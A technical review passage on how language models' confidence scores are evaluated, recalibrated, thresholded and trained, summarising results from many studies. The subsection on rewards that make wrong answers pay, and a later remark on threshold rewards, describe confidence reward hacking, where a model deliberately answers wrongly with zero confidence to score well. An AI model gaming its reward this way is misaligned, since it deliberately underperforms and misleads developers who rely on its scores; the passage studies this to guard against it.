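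Whether declining pays depends on what errors and checks cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for values that a program reads from financial documents. Let *q* be the chance that a value is right, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review, and *r* the chance that the value is still wrong after the review. Accepting the value costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. A review is therefore worthwhile if

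*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

If an error costs $100, a review costs $5 and 2% of values are still wrong after review, it is worth reviewing every value with less than a 93% chance of being right. If an error costs only $10, the cutoff falls to 48%.

That rule needs a probability for each answer. The risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage, needs only a ranking and a judgment of whether each answer is correct. The curve doesn't always rise steadily. In the earlier example of ten answers, the wrong ones are ranked fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth. Someone who wants at most 20% errors and stops the first time the error rate exceeds that limit would accept three answers, although accepting six would also meet it.

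### Spending a fixed checking budget

A team that can check only a fixed number of answers can start at the bottom of the ranking and work upwards, without needing probabilities. In the example, the four lowest-ranked answers include three of the four errors, while four answers chosen at random would include 1.6 on average. The bold and the hedged scores rank the same four answers lowest.

A real ranking can come close to the best possible result. *Confidence Comes from Experience* reports a test of Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates everyday apps. Withholding the least confident 10% of runs raised the success rate from 80.5% across all runs to 89.2% among the rest. If every withheld run had been a failure, the rate would have been 89.4%.

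The budget can also be a number of requests to a stronger model. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a much larger model. The smaller of the two solved 60% of the problems on its own, and the large model solved 86%. When the smaller model chose which problems to pass on, the two together solved 73%, compared with 65% when the same number of problems were passed on at random.

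A model can decline about the right number of problems but choose the wrong ones. Another training method produced a model that chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself, very close to the 81.8% it was able to solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every problem.

A ranking can also miss most of the errors that a model makes with high confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines such errors in answers to financial questions. When 20% of the answers were checked, choosing them with rankings based on the models' outputs caught 7–25% of the confident errors, while choosing them at random would catch 20%. Classifiers that use the models' internal activity caught 26–40%.

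A ranking that finds many errors may still find few that can be fixed. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) describes a test with 720 answers, half of them wrong, of which only 144 could be reviewed. Ranking the answers by their risk of being wrong caught about as many errors as ranking them by the expected value of a review. However, a fixed procedure could repair only about 43 of the errors found by risk, compared with 102 of those found by review value. Random review would have found about 32 repairable errors. If reviewers are supposed to correct answers and not just block them, the least confident answers may be the wrong ones to send them.

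### Why a single answer has no useful rank

Suppose a user asks one question and the model states a confidence of 0.96. In the bold set of scores, that answer ranked fourth of ten and was wrong. In the hedged set, the same answer scored 0.40 and also ranked fourth. A user who sees only one of these scores can't tell whether the answer is near the top or the bottom of the model's ranking.

Knowing an answer's rank isn't enough to decide whether to trust it. Suppose a model ranks its answers perfectly, with every wrong answer below every right one, and a user learns that an answer is in the least confident tenth. If the model is wrong on 1% of questions, nine out of ten answers in that tenth are still right. If it is wrong on 40% of questions, every answer in that tenth is wrong. The user needs the error rate at that rank, which only graded answers to similar questions can provide.

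A user could ask the model twenty similar questions with known answers and see where its confidence in the new answer ranks among them, but this would give at best a rough idea of whether the new answer is right. A ranking is more useful to someone with several unverified answers, who can use it to choose which to look up first.

### How much error thresholds remove

One way to get a ranking is self-verification, in which a model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is correct. The confidence score is the probability it gives to replying "True". In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested this on five open models with multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions).

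Phalod compared it with two forms of token confidence, one that averages the log-probabilities of an answer option's tokens and one that adds them up. Each picks the option with the highest score. Self-verification judged the answers picked by the average. These are the error rates for Qwen-7B, the strongest of the five models:

| Confidence score | ARC, 80% coverage | ARC, 50% coverage | TruthfulQA, 80% coverage | TruthfulQA, 50% coverage |
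|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, average | 0.369 | 0.362 | 0.444 | 0.392 |
| Self-verification | 0.271 | 0.121 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| Token confidence, sum | 0.235 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.257 |

On ARC, self-verification did nearly as well at 80% coverage as any ranking of the same answers could. The model got 39.8% of the questions wrong, so withholding 20 answers out of 100 could at best leave about 20 errors among the other 80, an error rate of 0.248. The summed score's error rate was 0.235, below that limit, so more of its answers must have been right before any were withheld. Its lead at 80% coverage therefore doesn't show that it ranked answers better, and its AUROC was lower than self-verification's (0.753 compared with 0.886).

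On TruthfulQA, the gain from self-verification was small, and the summed score did better on both error rate and AUROC. Phalod suggests, as a possible interpretation, that a model that has learned a misconception may confirm it when asked. For the smallest model, TinyLlama, self-verification had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so withholding its least confident answers would have raised the error rate among the rest.

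Accepting only the most confident answers improves accuracy less for stronger models, because they make fewer errors. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions covering abilities such as learning, attention and social reasoning. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, which gave a four-level confidence score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. In the same comparison, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained almost nothing, because it kept nearly every answer and the few it withdrew were right as often as the ones it kept.

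The figures at 30% coverage call for some caution because many answers tie when there are only four levels. Which of the tied answers count as the top 30% can depend on something arbitrary, such as their order in the file. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 81.1% at 10% coverage even though its AUROC was slightly below chance. Sonnet's result of 96.6% at 80% coverage is less vulnerable to this problem.

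DeepSeek-R1's ranking was almost exactly reversed. It was right on 85.3% of all questions but on only 11.3% of the tenth it ranked most confident. The answers it withdrew were right 98.6% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.031. Reversing the ranking would give 0.969, far above any other model's result, so the choices contained a lot of information about which answers were right. Perhaps the model, or the program that read its replies, confused the two options. Grading a few dozen answers would have revealed the problem, and even a team with a fixed budget should grade that many before relying on a ranking.

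Newer models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests twelve agents on questions about changes in land use and vegetation, which they answer by analysing decades of satellite data. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for the three weakest agents, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Flash. When the questions required mapping from images, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points, but its average confidence fell by only 0.03.

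### Thresholds compared with models trained to abstain

Developers can train a model to reply "I don't know" instead of applying a threshold afterwards. The two approaches are hard to compare because a trained model has its own coverage, which is the share of questions it answers. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right may or may not be better at abstaining than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right.

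Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore set the threshold so that both approaches answered the same share of questions. They then split the error rate into its causes:

risk = *r*<sub>0</sub>/*c* − *A* − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *D*

Here *c* is the coverage and *r*<sub>0</sub> is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. *D* is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. *A* is the net number of errors that training turned into right answers, divided by the number of questions answered.

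Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A threshold withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, or 23%. If training also corrects five of those errors, 11 remain, or 16%. The retrained model has a lower error rate, but it is no better at choosing when to abstain.

Zhang and colleagues found similar results in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on three sets of factual questions. TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions, had an average *D* of 84.3%. A threshold on the original model's answers reached 84.6% when the confidence score measured how much repeated answers varied in meaning, but only 59.5% when it used token confidence. TruthRL's advantage over the better threshold came from *A*, which averaged about five errors corrected per 100 questions answered.

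The researchers then trained the models only to answer correctly and applied a threshold afterwards using a classifier that read the models' internal activity. At equal coverage, this approach had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The lead is modest, but a developer can move a threshold at any time, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

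### Restoring the level with graded answers

A developer who has graded answers can turn a model's confidence scores into better probabilities without retraining the model. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compares the three standard methods. The first two start by converting a confidence *c* into log-odds, log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which are zero at 50%, positive above and negative below.

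Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number *T* and converts the result back into a probability. With *T* = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. A larger *T* moves every score closer to 50%, but no value of *T* can move a score past 50%. The method therefore fails for a model whose confidence is always above 50% but whose accuracy is below 50%. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of the ARC questions correctly, and temperature scaling reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.687 to 0.262.

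Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number *a* and then adds a number *b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2, a confidence of 95% becomes 72% and a confidence of 60% becomes 17%. Because *b* can move scores past 50%, this method cut Gemma's ECE to 0.030. The scores stay in the same order as long as *a* is positive, which it was for all 22 combinations of model and question set that Shen tested.

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as confidence rises. When a higher-ranked group of answers is less accurate than the group below it, the method merges the two. For the ten answers, it gives the values that improved the Brier score earlier: 1 for the top three, 2/3 for the next three, 1/2 for the next two and 0 for the last two.

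However, isotonic regression makes the ranking coarser. A developer could originally accept any number of the ten answers, but can now accept only three, six, eight or all ten. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. Its ECE was about as good as Platt scaling's, so a developer who needs to place a threshold precisely has good reason to prefer Platt.

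Stated confidence often has few distinct levels. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained by two different methods to state their confidence produced only 22 and 15 usable thresholds on mathematics problems, while a continuous score produced 372. On programming problems, one of the trained models gave half of its answers the highest confidence value it used, so no threshold could pick out its best quarter.

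Recalibration can greatly improve decisions without improving the ranking. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to Qwen3-14B's self-verification scores, using 500 graded trivia questions. On new trivia questions, the Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while the AUROC stayed at 0.779. The system released an answer only if its score was above a threshold *t*, set at 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in another. A right answer earned 1 − *t* points, a wrong one lost *t*, and abstaining earned nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above *t*.

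With the raw scores, the system answered 71% of the questions, got 36% of those wrong and lost 0.075 points per question. With the recalibrated scores, it answered 20%, got 23% of those wrong and gained 0.024 points per question. Further improvement required a better ranking. A copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to judge correctness raised the AUROC to 0.852. The system could then answer 31% of the questions and get 14.5% of those wrong.

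### Guaranteeing an error rate

A threshold for each answer and a limit on the average error rate can lead to different decisions. With the isotonic values above, a rule that accepts only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right accepts three of the ten. A rule that allows an average error rate of up to 20% among the accepted answers accepts six, because the three near-certain answers keep the average within the limit when three answers with only a two-thirds chance are added.

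The second rule is risky if the developer chooses the threshold and measures the result on the same answers. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gives an example with a 5% error limit. The model Kev-9B appeared to reach 12% coverage, but its coverage was 2% when the researchers fixed the threshold in advance on other data.

Even a threshold fixed in advance can look good by luck. The top three answers in the example contain no errors, but a system that is wrong 63% of the time would answer three in a row correctly about once in 20 attempts. Shen guards against this with the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest error rate that is plausible given the number of errors observed. At 95% confidence, 29 accepted answers with no errors are needed to show that the error rate is below 10%. A developer who tries many thresholds is more likely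 to find one that looks good by luck, so Shen divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, the requirement rises to 57 answers with no errors.

Shen applied this test to eleven small open models on two question sets, with 200 graded answers for each set. Only three of the 22 combinations passed at a limit of 20% errors, and none passed at 10%. Two of the three were Qwen models on ARC that were allowed to answer over 90% of the questions, so they passed mainly because they made few errors. The third, Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, depended on the ranking. It was wrong on 21.5% of all questions but on 14.2% of the 43.6% it was allowed to answer.

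The models that failed at 10% may still have been accurate enough. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only about 8% of new ARC questions, but 200 graded answers were probably too few to prove that its error rate was below 10%.

### Conformal risk control

Like the conformal filter for claims described earlier, conformal risk control sets a threshold from graded answers. It limits the average loss on new ones. For whole answers, the loss can be 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With *n* graded answers and a limit of *α*, the developer lowers the threshold as far as possible while

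(accepted errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With the ten answers and a limit of 20%, the developer can allow one accepted error, since 2/11 is about 18%. This means accepting everything ranked above the second error, which is in seventh place. A new answer is wrongly accepted only if it is one of the two highest-ranked errors among all eleven answers. If the new answer is equally likely to be any of the eleven, the chance of this is at most 2/11.

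That "if" is the central assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability. It means that nothing but chance distinguishes the new answers from the graded ones.

The limit is on accepted errors as a share of all answers, including the ones the system withholds. Terven and colleagues point out that this differs from a limit on the error rate among the answers people see. If the system accepts 60% of answers and 18% of all answers are accepted errors, then 30% of the accepted answers are wrong. A company that promises its customers an error rate probably means the rate among the answers they see.

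In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) use the name for a method that does limit the error rate among accepted answers, with the same Clopper–Pearson bound as Shen. They tested it on three small open models answering ARC questions, with the error limit set at 10%. The error rate exceeded that limit in 9–11% of 500 random splits of the data, although the method is meant to keep this to at most 5% of splits. One likely reason is that they chose among 100 thresholds without Shen's correction.

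### When new questions differ from the graded ones

Salem and colleagues tested what happens when exchangeability fails by setting the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then applying it to a set in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B's error rate now exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. Its average error rate was 9.9%, so many of these violations must have been small, but the safety margin had disappeared.

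Setting a separate threshold for each group can solve this problem. In the earlier example of history and chemistry questions, any single threshold that accepts all five right answers also accepts four wrong ones. Thresholds of 0.92 for history and 0.60 for chemistry accept all five and no wrong ones. When Salem and colleagues set a threshold for each level of difficulty, Qwen3-4B stayed within the limit in every trial.

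This result could have been an artifact of defining difficulty by the model's own confidence. When difficulty was defined by another model's confidence instead, a single threshold exceeded the limit in 31–39% of trials across the three models, and separate thresholds did so in 2–7%.

Group-specific thresholds require separate graded answers for each group. To guarantee an error rate below 10% in five groups at once, with 95% confidence overall, each group needs at least 44 accepted answers, even if all of them are correct. With a version that also used a shared threshold for small groups, Qwen3-4B's coverage on an ordinary mix of questions fell from 85% to 48%. Group-specific thresholds help only if the developer has chosen the right groups and can tell which group a new question belongs to.

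Thresholds set on one task may not keep errors within the limit on a new one. Shen set thresholds on ARC to limit errors to 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, Llama 3.1 8B by 30 percentage points. Recalibrating the scores separately for each task brought Gemma 3 12B from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, but didn't improve Llama's result, because its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA.

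Terven and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved from trivia to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. At the threshold of 0.65, at least 65% of the released answers should have been right, but the automatic grader marked 63% of them wrong. A partial check by hand found that some of the answers marked wrong were correct. The system had done well on trivia, and its scores still had an AUROC of 0.648 on NQ-Open.

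Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the task. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, 20.3% of the accepted answers were wrong, twice the limit. Resetting the threshold using graded answers to the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

Setting thresholds takes a manageable number of new graded answers. Salem and colleagues also set them from scratch for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC, again with a limit of 10% errors. With 25 graded answers, the method could not accept any new answers. It accepted 28% with 50 graded answers, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500. But the grades have to be accurate. When the researchers reversed a random tenth of the grades for Qwen3-4B, the error rate stayed low, but the share of answers accepted fell from 85% to 9% because the method treated many right answers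 as confident mistakes.

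## Training models to report better levels or better order

Recalibration can correct the level of a model's confidence but can't improve a poor ranking, whereas training can change both. Most of the methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Whether the level or the order improves depends on how confidence affects the reward.

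### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

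If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term on the right depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so a model gets the highest average reward by reporting its confidence honestly. An honest model's average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases its reward.

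A model can still collect much of this reward without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so its overall accuracy is 60%:

| Stated confidence | Average penalty | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 0.363 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% for easy questions, 30% for hard ones | 0.150 | 0 | 0.81 |

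More than half of the possible improvement comes from learning the average accuracy. The last step earns a further reward, so RLCR also favors a better order, but ECE is already zero by then.

In practice, RLCR improved both. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. They then tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on and on unfamiliar ones. Each cell compares training for correctness alone with RLCR:

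| Training and test | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, unfamiliar tasks | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same task | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Mathematics, unfamiliar tasks | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.49 → 0.25 |

Other signals ranked the answers better in two of these tests. On HotpotQA, the token confidence of the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, although its ECE was 0.36. In mathematics, a separate classifier that judged that model's answers had the same ECE as RLCR (0.10) but a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67).

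### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

With a Brier penalty and no reward for correctness, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. RLCR's reward prevents it only because the penalty is light enough relative to the reward for correctness. If the penalty had a weight of *k*, an answer with probability *p* of being right, given with confidence *p*, would earn *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average. With *k* = 2, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would average −0.12, while a deliberate mistake at zero confidence would score 0. When *k* is 1 or less, the deliberate mistake never scores higher on average.

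Zhang and colleagues used the log score in LoVEC. However it is weighted against the reward for correctness, this score can leave a model better off failing on purpose. If a right answer earns an extra point, an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right still gets −0.23 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets 0. A larger bonus only moves the problem to less likely answers. Tan and colleagues found models exploiting rewards with this flaw on ordinary question sets.

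This kind of gaming would improve both ECE and AUROC, because the deliberate mistakes are perfectly calibrated and rank below all other answers. A developer can detect it only by also measuring accuracy.

### Models that try too few numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only if the model outputs it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines the "confidence prior", the distribution of confidence values a model outputs before this training begins. Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and most of their wrong answers still came with high confidence.

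Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states either 95% or 30%. Stating 30% earns more reward, but if the model does so in only one attempt out of a hundred, each training step pushes it towards that value about 25 times less strongly than if it did so in half its attempts.

This could explain why AUROC did not improve while the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, the diagnosis is somewhat too strong, because the reward did improve the order: RLCR's AUROC on the test benchmarks was well above the original model's.

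The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. The model attempts each question 50 times. The target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the share of attempts that were right and that attempt's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 attempts were right, the target is 0.80 for the right ones and 0.30 for the wrong ones, so the average target is still 0.60. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target, since 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. The model is trained on the confidence values in all the examples, but on the reasoning only in the right ones.

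These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which trained on mathematics:

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy / AUROC / ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy / AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% / 0.719 / 0.344 | 45.4% / 0.657 / 0.469 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% / 0.732 / 0.315 | 43.9% / 0.642 / 0.515 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% / 0.799 / 0.142 | 46.4% / 0.612 / 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% / 0.824 / 0.145 | 44.0% / 0.694 / 0.312 |
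| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% / 0.863 / 0.086 | 45.7% / 0.713 / 0.182 |

On unfamiliar tasks, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but worsened the ranking, as measured by AUROC. Adding RLCR afterwards raised AUROC above its original value. CalibSFT also improved both measures on familiar and unfamiliar tasks when combined with four other reinforcement learning methods.

The scale also affected the order. With CalibSFT and RLCR, the AUROC in mathematics was 0.796 when the model could only report "low", "medium" or "high", and 0.863 when it could report any value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

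### Rewarding the order directly

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, designed RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward), which uses stated confidence only to rank answers. The method pools 1,536 answers to 48 questions and sorts them from most to least confident. A right answer adds points according to its place, and a wrong answer in that place subtracts the same number. The points for each place are the weight that AURC gives to an error there, multiplied by the number of answers. Among ten answers, first place is worth 2.93 points and last place 0.10, so the reward depends mostly on the answers a user would accept first. The bold and hedged scores in the earlier example would receive the same reward.

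The total reward for a batch is highest when the answers are in order of their chance of being right. But each answer gets its own reward, which on average is 2*p* − 1 times the points for its place, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right does best at the very top, as does one with a 95% chance. A model that fully followed this incentive would give both answers 100% confidence and give zero confidence to every answer with less than a 50% chance. Tan and colleagues also note that the reward doesn't necessarily encourage calibrated confidence. Training did not go that far in Luo and colleagues' experiments. On medical questions, for example, only 3% of the answers had 100% confidence.

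Luo and colleagues compared RLSR with RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives RLCR's result first:

| Training and test | AURC | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 0.51 / 0.44 | 53.5% / 66.0% | 0.05 / 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, unfamiliar tasks | 0.46 / 0.41 | 53.5% / 62.0% | 0.23 / 0.28 |
| Mathematics, same task | 0.26 / 0.24 | 76.7% / 78.8% | 0.12 / 0.18 |
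| Mathematics, unfamiliar tasks | 0.47 / 0.45 | 57.3% / 58.5% | 0.21 / 0.34 |

(The paper prints the 0.28 as −0.28, which is impossible for ECE, so the minus sign is presumably a mistake.)

RLSR had better AURC but worse ECE than RLCR in every row. Its lead in a test on medical exam questions is less convincing. The researchers set thresholds to reach 75% accuracy and applied them to 1,273 new questions. RLSR reached 78.9% and RLCR 72.2%, but RLSR had only about 38 accepted answers and RLCR about 18. RLCR would have exceeded the target if one more of its accepted answers had been right.

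*ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates answering from stating confidence, much as CURE does for claims in long answers. The model first gives an answer, which stays fixed while training adjusts only the confidence, so the model can't earn a better confidence reward by answering badly. The method estimates how likely an answer is to be right by sampling several answers to the question, and it rewards confidence that ranks answers in the same order as these estimates.

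*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) describes ORCE as measuring how much each confidence value contributes to the rank correlation between confidence and estimated success rate. Suppose three questions have estimated success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the model's confidences are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.40. The first two confidences are in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.5. Changing 0.80 to 0.90 raises it to 1, so training should favor 0.90 for the first question. Any higher value would work equally well, because the correlation depends only on order.

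Li and colleagues report better calibration, better prediction of errors and largely unchanged accuracy. Since a rank correlation can't correct the level of confidence, the better calibration probably comes from another part of the training, such as an earlier supervised stage.

Some methods compare only answers to the same question. The method in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes a model unless its confidence in a right answer exceeds its confidence in a wrong one by a set margin. With a margin of 0.2, a confidence of 0.8 in the right answer and 0.7 in the wrong one would produce a penalty of 0.1. The penalty teaches a model to pick the best of several attempts at a question, but not to rank its answers to different questions.

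### Conflicting results

Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested the rewards from RLSR and ORCE against RLCR and their own method, CARE, also using Qwen2.5-7B. These are the AURCs, where lower is better:

| Training and test | RLCR | RLSR's reward | ORCE's reward | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same task | 0.193 | 0.217 | 0.236 | 0.125 |
| Mathematics, unfamiliar tasks | 0.387 | 0.510 | 0.409 | 0.377 |
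| HotpotQA, same task | 0.061 | 0.086 | 0.107 | 0.044 |
| HotpotQA, unfamiliar tasks | 0.366 | 0.377 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Rodriguez and Rohrbach found RLSR worse than RLCR in all four settings, the opposite of what Luo and colleagues found. Each team was comparing its own method with a rival's. Rodriguez and Rohrbach used the published RLCR models but had to retrain RLSR in their own setup, which may not have suited it. Ties could also matter, since Rodriguez and Rohrbach accepted tied answers together, while Luo and colleagues' AURC formula assumes there are no ties. Until a third team repeats the comparison, there is no good reason to prefer RLSR to RLCR.

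The result for ORCE is even weaker evidence, because Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed the separation between answer and confidence training that is central to ORCE. They trained the two together to compare the rewards alone.

CARE rewards confidence relative to a threshold. For each of several error limits between 0 and 25%, it finds the threshold that accepts the most answers in a batch while keeping errors within the limit. Right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it earn the square of their distance from it, and the rest lose that amount. With a threshold of 0.5, a right answer at 0.7 earns 0.04 and one at 0.3 loses 0.04. The reward therefore depends on the size of the confidence values as well as their order. CARE also rewards the model for using varied values, which reduces ties.

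In mathematics, CARE had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.678 for RLCR. It could accept 42.4% of answers while keeping errors among them to at most 5%, compared with 0.8% for RLCR. The 42.4% is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the verdicts on the test answers. Without the reward for staying on the right side of the thresholds, the share fell to 16.3%, so variety alone wasn't enough to reach 42.4%.

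The batch also had to include different questions. With thresholds based on 32 answers to a single question, AURC was 0.199, no better than RLCR's. With 384 answers to 12 questions, it was 0.125. Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute the difference to noisy thresholds in small batches, but the model also can't learn from a single-question batch how that question compares with others.

### What a better order costs

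These gains in order do not consistently reduce accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, CARE was less accurate than RLCR after mathematics training (53.6% against 56.6%) but more accurate after HotpotQA training (58.0% against 56.2%). In the same tests, RLSR's reward did much worse than RLCR after mathematics training (43.9%) but better after HotpotQA training (58.8%). Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that a model can still game the threshold reward if it is given too much weight, by writing terrible answers with zero confidence.

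Separating confidence from answering may protect accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that confidence will order answers better. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that its method, DCPO, improves calibration while keeping accuracy competitive. In the study of confidence priors, DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR in mathematics (0.122 against 0.145), but also a lower AUROC (0.782 against 0.824) and slightly lower accuracy.

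The loss of calibration is clearer for RLSR, whose reward doesn't depend on the level. It is also easier to repair, because Platt scaling can correct the level without changing the order. Rodriguez and Rohrbach applied Platt scaling to RLCR and CARE, using 1,000 graded mathematics answers. CARE's ECE was then 0.125 in mathematics and RLCR's was 0.087. On unfamiliar tasks, CARE's was still 0.221 and RLCR's 0.257, so neither model's numbers were safe to use as probabilities there.

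CalibSFT followed by RLCR improved both level and order, so a trade-off between them isn't inevitable. A developer who has graded answers from the task at hand and wants to choose which answers to accept can reasonably give up some calibration for a better ranking. The loss of calibration does more harm to a user who gets a single number and can't recalibrate it.

### Training for faithful reports

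All of these rewards depend on whether answers are right. Other training tries to make a model's stated confidence match its internal confidence. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) uses token confidence as the internal measure, and it worked on some models but not on others.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a confidence number for each sentence, and the main reward is for numbers close to the sentence's sampling agreement. Smaller rewards for correctness and for calibration against the facts discourage the model from becoming faithful at the expense of accuracy.

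The "metacognitive feedback" comes from asking the model how faithful its numbers are. If three of four numbers are close enough to the sampling agreement, the true share is 0.75. The method computes

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − true share)²

and multiplies the learning signal for faithfulness by 1 + *Z*, but only for responses that are more faithful than average. A prediction of 0.65 gives a multiplier of 1.99, and a much worse prediction of 0.25 still gives 1.75. Part of any benefit may therefore come simply from giving faithfulness more weight.

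The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the Brier score compares the model's internal confidence with whether its answers were right:

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Without metacognitive feedback | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
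| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Without metacognitive feedback | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

With the feedback, both models reported their internal confidence more faithfully, but Llama's internal confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct, which more faithful reporting doesn't fix.

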